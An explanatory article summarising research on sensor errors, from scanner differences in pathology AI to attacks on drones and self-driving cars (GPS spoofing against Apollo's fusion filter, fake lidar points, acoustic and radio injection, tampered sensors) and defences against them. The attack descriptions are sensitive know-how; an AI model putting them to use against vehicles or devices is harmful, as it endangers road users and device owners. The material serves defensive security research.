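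Raw values depend on a sensor's colour filters, its noise and the value it records in darkness. The processing subtracted the dark value, balanced the colours and evened out the brightness, using settings tuned to each sensor. Both sets of pictures therefore came out in a similar form. Slide scanners also process their images, but each manufacturer does it differently, so processing can add differences as well as remove them.

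### Calibrating colour with a glass slide

Physical colour calibration gives scanners a common standard. A laboratory scans a slide with patches of dyed material whose true colours are known. Software compares the recorded colours with the true ones and builds a correction, which it applies to every later image from that scanner.

In *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners*, Ji, Salmon and colleagues (2023) tested this on a prostate-grading system trained on slides from a single scanner. They compared it with two software methods that need no special slide. Macenko normalisation estimates the stain colours in each image and adjusts them to match a reference. CycleGAN is a neural network trained to redraw images in the style of a reference. The table shows how well the system's grades agreed with a pathologist's, where 1 is perfect agreement.

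| Hospital | Test slides | No correction | Calibration slide | Macenko | CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karolinska | 229 | 0.354 | 0.738 | 0.650 | 0.655 |
| Aarhus | 72 | 0.423 | 0.452 | 0.408 | 0.368 |
| Stavanger | 860 | 0.439 | 0.619 | 0.281 | 0.623 |

Only the calibration slide improved the grades at all three hospitals, although the small gain at Aarhus could be due to chance. CycleGAN did slightly better at Stavanger, where it had 368 slides to learn from, and worse than no correction at Aarhus, where it had 30. *Residual-CycleGAN based Camera Adaptation for Robust Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) also found mixed results for CycleGAN on photographs of the retina, where it improved the grading of eye disease for two camera brands and worsened it for two others.

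The calibration slide mainly corrected shifts that AUC doesn't measure. At Stavanger, the AUC for detecting cancer rose only from 0.976 to 0.982. But at a threshold chosen on other slides, the system detected 90.4% of cancerous slides, up from 51.8%.

The hospitals supplied different slides, so the study doesn't isolate the scanner's effect as scanning the same slides on each scanner would. One of the researchers worked for the company that makes the calibration slide. The method can't correct blur or differences in staining, or recover colours that the scanner clipped. Ji and colleagues calibrated the training images as well as the test images, so a model trained on uncorrected images might need retraining to get the full benefit.

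### Training for consistent answers

Another approach is to train a model to ignore the scanner. Carloni and colleagues added a small network after the foundation model and trained it on 54 specimens, each scanned on all six machines. This training, ScanGen, makes the numbers for the same specimen on different scanners more similar, and those for different specimens on the same scanner less similar. Without the second goal, the network could meet the first by giving every specimen the same numbers.

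ScanGen reduced the variation between scanners by 8% to 69%, depending on the foundation model, and slightly raised the AUC for all five models. Training on only three kinds of scanner still reduced the variation across all six by 27%. The variety of scanners mattered more than their number alone, since two similar scanners from the same manufacturer appeared most often in the worst combinations.

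*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) applies a similar idea to the foundation models themselves. Its method, SPECTRA, used a public collection covering 46 tissue types, 13 staining methods and seven scanners. The researchers kept two scanners and three staining methods out of training, then tested whether each of seven models could pick out, from 256 candidates, the image of the same piece of tissue from another scanner. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from between 75% and 98% to at least 99% for every model, although the tissue itself had also appeared in training.

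Despite these gains, four of the seven models became less accurate on average in their predicted probabilities, which Thiringer and colleagues had found to shift between scanners. Accuracy also fell by about 5 percentage points in nearly every comparison on one set of cancer images. The tests don't show whether the models stopped relying on clues about where a slide came from or lost useful biological information.

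A simpler correction might be enough if each scanner shifted a model's numbers by a fixed amount. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) suggests that the shift is close to fixed. But in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) learned from paired scans, then estimated the shift from a single scan, and reduced the distance between scanners by only 16.3% to 38.5%. Either the shift isn't that simple or one scan isn't enough to estimate it fully.

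Consistency training can also work without paired scans. Ryu and colleagues' method, SimCons, digitally changes the colours of a training image and penalises the network if its answer changes. The best version raised the overlap for the worst pair of scanners from 75.6 to 85.4, and accuracy on a separate test set from 80.0 to 82.1. Too strong a penalty lowered accuracy, because a network can be perfectly consistent by giving every image the same answer.

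### Training on more scanners

Developers can also train a model on slides from many scanners. This requires no calibration slide or paired scans, but it does require a large and varied collection. *HERO* (2026) describes a foundation model trained on about 575,000 slides from three scanner platforms. The model scored highest on a test of robustness to differences between hospitals, although the closest competing models were trained on far more slides.

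Varied training data helps but doesn't solve the problem. In Aubreville's study, training on a collection from two other sources raised the average score on unfamiliar scanners from 0.359 to 0.523, still below the 0.683 for a familiar one. *Mind the Gap* (2022) found that training on images from several scanners didn't fully close the performance gap in outlining tumours, and every network did worst on a scanner whose images had been in its training data.

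A new scanner may also differ from every scanner used to make the training images. A laboratory can scan a calibration slide on the new machine before using it for patients, but this corrects only colour. To check whether other differences change a model's answers, the laboratory would have to rescan some old slides and compare the model's answers on the old and new scans.

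## When a false reading becomes a wrong decision, and what prevents it

A false reading does harm only if a machine acts on it, and most machines don't act on a single reading. A drone keeps correcting its position as new readings arrive, a car compares several sensors, and recognition software ignores much of the noise in its input. Xiao and colleagues examine these three features, which they call closed-loop control, multi-sensor fusion and intelligent perception. Each keeps some false readings from doing harm but makes others more harmful.

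### Feedback control

In feedback (closed-loop) control, a machine measures the result of its last action and uses the measurement to choose its next action. A drone that tilts to the left speeds up its left-hand propellers, measures the tilt again and repeats this until it is level.

Fast oscillating errors mostly cancel out when software adds up a gyroscope's readings to find a drone's angle. If the gyroscope reports a false rotation that swings between plus and minus 1 radian per second at frequency f, the error in the angle swings by 1/(2πf) radians either side of its average. That is about 1.8 degrees at 5 Hz and about 91 degrees at 0.1 Hz. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that flight controllers are immune to most oscillating errors above about 5 Hz. Aliasing is therefore especially harmful in motion sensors, because it turns a vibration that would have had little effect on the drone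 into a slow false movement that the flight controller acts to correct.

A drone that corrects a tilt that doesn't exist ends up actually tilted. Gimbals turned a drone's camera towards the wrong person in the same way, by correcting for movement that hadn't happened. Constant errors grow even faster in a position estimate than in a heading estimate, because software has to add up acceleration twice to get position, but turning rate only once to get heading. A constant false acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared puts the estimated position out by 5 metres after 10 seconds and by 180 metres after a minute.

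Feedback can also help expose a false reading, because the software has a record of its own commands. Software that has just commanded a left turn can raise an alarm or switch to a safe mode if the gyroscope indicates a right turn.

### When fusion relies on one sensor

Sensor fusion usually limits the damage from one bad sensor by giving it little weight or rejecting its readings. The most common method in self-driving research is the Kalman filter, which first predicts the car's position from its motion and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. In one dimension, the correction is

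new estimate = x + K(z − x), with K = P/(P + R),

where x is the predicted position, z is the measured position, and P and R are the squares of their typical errors.

Suppose the prediction is typically wrong by 10 cm and GPS by 30 cm. K is then 0.1, so a GPS reading that is 50 cm too far left moves the estimate by only 5 cm. If the prediction's typical error rises to 30 cm, K becomes 0.5 and the same reading moves the estimate by 25 cm.

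The software also discards outliers, typically when (z − x)²/(P + R) exceeds 3.841. It rejects GPS readings more than 62 cm from the more certain prediction, or more than 83 cm from the less certain one. When the prediction is less certain, the software therefore accepts larger errors and gives them more weight.

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) studied what this means for Baidu's Apollo self-driving software, which combines GPS, lidar and motion sensors. They assumed an attacker was following the car and sending it false GPS signals. Like fake lidar pulses, these signals are a borderline case of sensory dissonance, but the filter treats a false position the same way whatever caused it.

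Fusion usually kept the error too small to take the car off the road, which requires an error of more than 90 cm. Even when the researchers chose the most damaging false GPS positions, the error was less than 50 cm in 71% of the results. In a few cases, though, the error grew exponentially, starting when ordinary sensor noise and inaccuracies in the software had made the filter unusually uncertain. The estimate then moved towards the false GPS position until the software rejected the lidar's correct position as an outlier.

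The researchers then designed an attack that waits for such a moment. They tested it by replaying sensor data recorded on six real drives, not on a moving car. When the attack could continue for two minutes, it produced an error large enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts, and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. Those figures use the best attack settings for each recording. When the researchers chose the settings in advance, the averages were 84.2% and 80.7%.

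### Random and designed errors

Trained recognition models tolerate random corruption fairly well because they can still use the undamaged parts of the data. For example, random stripes on a stop sign had almost no effect in the earlier experiments, unlike stripes designed to confuse the network. Researchers find such patterns by repeatedly adjusting the injected signal and keeping the changes that make the model's answer worse.

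A designed error can also be small. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes lidar attacks in which a few carefully placed false points make a model detect an object. The attacker doesn't have to reproduce the thousands of points a real car might return. The paper also describes a sticker that has no effect until sound disturbs the camera's stabiliser and blurs the picture, so someone who tested the sticker alone would conclude that it was harmless.

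### Following an error through a self-driving car

Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and drew error-propagation graphs to work out which errors can affect the brakes or steering. Each point in a graph is an error, such as the lidar detecting a car that isn't there, and each arrow shows the condition under which one error causes the next. They also rated how precisely an attacker could control each error, how reliably it lasted from frame to frame, how large it was and how close to the car it appeared.

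An attacker can make a car brake hard by adding a false vehicle to its lidar data. The simpler method is to place the false vehicle directly in front of the car, but this is difficult within about 5 metres, because an object that close should contain many points and an attacker can add only a limited number. The attacker can instead place the false vehicle farther away and make it move. The tracking software then follows it, the prediction software extends its path into the car's own, and the car brakes to avoid the predicted collision.

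The second route requires the error to last. If an attack works in 90% of frames, and each frame is independent, it works in six frames in a row only 53% of the time. At 70% per frame, that falls to 12%. Tracking software can bridge some of the gaps. This is meant to keep real objects in view, but it also helps false ones persist.

The graphs rely on expert judgement, and two researchers drew each one separately before agreeing on a final version. In a survey of 15 specialists, at least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on every measure of accuracy, but only 53% approved of how they represented uncertainty. The specialists judged papers they had written or knew well, so they could spot mistakes but may also have been inclined to agree with the papers' claims.

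The review also shows that many laboratory attacks are weak evidence about complete vehicles. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion. Many researchers had also used simplified driving software. Some prediction attacks target a neural network that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Apollo also makes no prediction for objects that are barely moving. One published attack makes a parked car seem about to drive off, but according to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, Apollo would make no prediction for that car.

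Other errors are dangerous only in particular situations. For example, a delay in detecting another car matters much more if the two cars are approaching each other quickly.

Testing components separately can also miss dangerous combinations. Zhang, Luo and colleagues demonstrated three with recorded driving data. Switching a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second made the tracking software discard the car's history, so the system temporarily stopped predicting its path. Delaying the lidar data by one second made a detector that combined lidar and cameras miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. An error of less than a metre in the car's own position made another vehicle seem likely to accelerate towards it. The researchers give no success rates for these demonstrations, and none was run on a moving car.

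### How practical the attacks are

Xiao and colleagues rate published attacks by distance, cost, equipment size and the knowledge they require. The ratings differ mainly by the kind of signal:

| Signal | Distance | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound at microphones | Up to about 20 metres | Longer range requires less portable equipment |
| Sound at motion sensors | Up to about 8 metres | Attacker must know the resonant frequency |
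| Lasers at cameras or microphones | More than 10 metres | Beam must stay on the sensor |
| Radio waves at wiring | Often 10 cm or less | Equipment is often bulky and can cost over $10,000 |
| Interference along cables | Sometimes more than 10 metres | Attacker must know which frequencies affect the sensor |

These are the longest distances researchers demonstrated, so they don't show how often attacks work at those ranges. Xiao and colleagues add that researchers tend to choose conditions that favour success. But limits on distance and equipment don't protect against accidental interference from inside a device, such as vibration from a drone's own motors.

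### Filters and shields

Better filters and more linear amplifiers reduce false signals before they reach the converter. But a filter works only if the false signal has a different frequency from the real one, so it can't help once a microphone has turned ultrasound into speech.

Shielding blocks some signals from reaching the sensor. Metal can keep out radio waves, and foam can absorb sound. A thicker shield keeps out a stronger magnetic field, but Barua and Al Faruque argue that no shield is thick enough to keep out every field, however strong. A shield must also let through whatever the sensor is supposed to measure. Xiao and colleagues describe a related trade-off, in which making a sensor more sensitive to weak signals also makes it easier to disturb.

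Some magnetic current sensors use two sensing elements to reduce errors from outside magnetic fields. The sensor subtracts one element's output from the other's, which cancels any outside field that affects both equally. The field from the current being measured affects them differently, so its signal remains. The method works less well if the outside field is stronger at one element than at the other.

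### Sampling at random moments

Random sampling times can turn a steady alias into noise. In the earlier example, an accelerometer taking 200 samples a second recorded a 5,000 Hz vibration as a constant value. If the vibration swings between plus and minus 1 metre per second squared and every sample falls at its peak, it adds a constant error of 1 metre per second squared.

Suppose the converter delays each sample by a random amount of up to 0.2 milliseconds, the length of one cycle. Delays of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 milliseconds give false readings of 1, 0, −1 and 0, which average zero. A real movement that repeats once a second changes by at most 0.13% of its amplitude in that time, so the delays don't noticeably affect it.

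The vibration still adds noise. A single false reading has a typical size of about 0.7, and averaging 100 readings reduces this to about 0.07. At 200 samples a second, that takes half a second, which may be too slow to keep a drone level.

Trippel and colleagues, who proposed random sampling for accelerometers, also suggested averaging pairs of samples taken half a cycle apart. For the 5,000 Hz vibration, the two samples would be 0.1 milliseconds apart and would cancel exactly. But 16% of a 5,500 Hz vibration would remain, and a 10,000 Hz vibration wouldn't be reduced at all.

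Barua and Al Faruque point out that neither method removes a constant false signal, such as the one that lopsided clipping produces in an accelerometer. Neither can recover a signal once the sensor has saturated. The random pulse timing in newer lidars doesn't stop a flood of pulses from hiding real objects.

### Spare sensors and dummy sensors

If two sensors each give a false reading 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are wrong at once only 0.01% of the time. If the same interference causes both errors, the sensors could both be wrong 1% of the time, in which case the second sensor adds no protection.

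Sensors of different designs are less likely to share an error. Different types of motion sensor, for example, usually have different resonant frequencies, so one tone is unlikely to affect them all. Xiao and colleagues suggest building several moving masses with different resonances into a single accelerometer. This could be cheaper than adding a second sensor to a drone, which requires changes to the circuit board and the flight software.

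But different sensors may still share wiring. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) show in *PowerRadio* that interference can reach sensors through the ground wires that connect a home's electrical devices for safety. Xiao and colleagues conclude that spare sensors are ineffective against interference that travels along cables, because it can reach all of them. Separating the sensors' power supplies, or filtering the power to each sensor, addresses this weakness more directly than adding another sensor to the same circuit.

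A dummy sensor uses a similar idea for a different purpose. It has the same electronics as the real sensor but doesn't respond to the quantity the real one measures, so any signal it records must be interference. A dummy temperature sensor, for instance, would pick up radio waves but not heat.

Software could also subtract the dummy's signal from the real sensor's reading, but the two sensors are in slightly different places, so interference can affect them differently. If it adds 1 volt to the real sensor and 0.9 volts to the dummy, subtraction leaves an error of 0.1 volts. Subtraction also fails when the real sensor has saturated, as Barua and Al Faruque note. A dummy is therefore more reliable for detecting interference than for correcting the reading.

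### Covered pixels as an alarm

Radio interference can corrupt a camera's picture while the data travels from the image sensor to the processor, causing bright dots and, when whole rows are lost, coloured strips. Building a matching dummy for millions of pixels would be impractical, but many image sensors already have something close to one in the pixels under an opaque cover along their edge. These pixels measure the small signal that remains in complete darkness so that software can subtract it from the picture.

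Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, detected interference using pixels that the scene can't affect. A large variation between these pixels suggests that something else has affected them. The standard deviation of their values averaged 1.5 levels without interference and 40.4 with it, while their average brightness rose only from 15.9 to 23.8.

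For each of four image sensors, the researchers set a threshold at which false alarms and missed attacks were equally common. Both error rates ranged from 0.9% to 4.2% across the sensors. The check took about 0.14 milliseconds per frame on a small computer, while a neural network that did the same job took at least 100 milliseconds.

One of the sensors has a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, which would still produce nearly one false alarm a second at 30 frames a second. The software would therefore have to wait for several suspicious frames before acting. Zhang, Yang and colleagues calculate that an attack would have almost no chance of escaping detection for 30 frames in a row. Their calculation assumes that each frame is an independent chance to detect the attack, but interference too weak to detect in one frame will probably be too weak in the next.

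The tests also had limits. Most commercial sensors don't give users access to the covered pixels, so the researchers covered ordinary ones. The transmitter was between 5 and 20 cm from the camera, and at 20 cm it neither visibly damaged the picture nor triggered the detector. The shortest burst lasted 6.7 milliseconds, about a fifth of a frame. The tests didn't cover attacks with much shorter bursts timed to miss the covered pixels, which might be harder to detect.

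### Checks against physical expectations

Software can also reject readings that are physically implausible. A car can't move 10 metres sideways between two frames, and a solid object in front of a wall should leave a gap in the lidar points behind it. The camera program that rejected a suspicious exposure before merging used the same approach.

The main difficulty is deciding how much change to allow, because a strict limit raises false alarms when something real happens suddenly and a loose one lets slow errors through. The GPS attack on Apollo exploited the filter's tolerance by starting with small errors that it accepted and increasing them later. Zhang, Luo and colleagues likewise judge that checks on a vehicle's planned actions work best against large or persistent errors.

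Sensors that send out their own signal can also stop transmitting at random moments and treat anything they receive then as false, since no genuine echo should arrive. Barua and Al Faruque report that researchers bypassed one such system with a low-cost circuit. The method cannot be used with ordinary cameras and microphones, because they send out no signal.

### Testing for signals that should have no effect

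An engineer has to expose a sensor to sound, light and radio waves at many strengths and frequencies to find the unintended responses that ordinary accuracy tests miss. The engineer should test the finished product as well as the separate sensor. Xiao and colleagues learned from developers that vibration sensors in certain places on a circuit board gave inaccurate readings because the whole system resonated.

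There are too many possible signals to try by hand. *PhyFuzz* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes automating the search with physical signal fuzzing, based on a method software testers use to find inputs that make programs fail.

Xiao and colleagues recommend concentrating fixes on signals that the sensor converts efficiently enough to cause harm. For older sensors that can't be redesigned, they suggest listing the known weaknesses in the datasheet so product designers can compensate for them.

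### Sensors altered before delivery

These tests assume that a weakness is accidental and that other copies of the sensor share it. *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers sensors that somebody has altered during design, manufacture or repair. Such a sensor works normally until it receives a chosen sound, light or radio signal, and then gives false readings.

The researchers tested two kinds of alteration, one that adds a small circuit that stays inactive until it receives the chosen signal and one that strengthens a weakness sensors already have. In one temperature sensor, lengthening a wire from 1 to 10 cm increased the largest errors that radio waves could cause from −2.2 and +5.6 degrees to −11.6 and +27.1 degrees. A minor change to a microphone let ultrasound produce recognisable commands, while an unaltered copy recorded only noise.

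Across 14 altered sensors, the chosen signal produced the intended error in 82 to 100% of attempts. Without it, readings were at least 97.8% similar to those of an unaltered sensor. The added circuits never activated by accident in the tests, which lasted 72 hours for the light sensors. In simulations, false readings made a car fail to brake and an aircraft roll and lose height.

Most of the alterations were prototypes on separate circuit boards that an inspector would easily see. In one microphone module, the added parts covered only about 6 × 2 mm, but the researchers didn't test whether inspectors would notice it. They also didn't try to pass an altered sensor through a real supply chain.

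Existing checks would catch some of these altered sensors. An added circuit may change a sensor's electrical resistance or its faint radio emissions, and a laboratory can check for either change by comparing the sensor with a trusted copy. Wang and colleagues expect emissions tests to miss alterations that only adjust existing parts, and resistance tests to struggle with a change as small as a longer wire. Testing with unusual signals could activate a simple trigger, but not one that requires a particular sequence or a longer exposure than the test allows. Shielding can block the trigger even if nobody has found the alteration, unless the sensor needs to receive that kind of signal to do its job.
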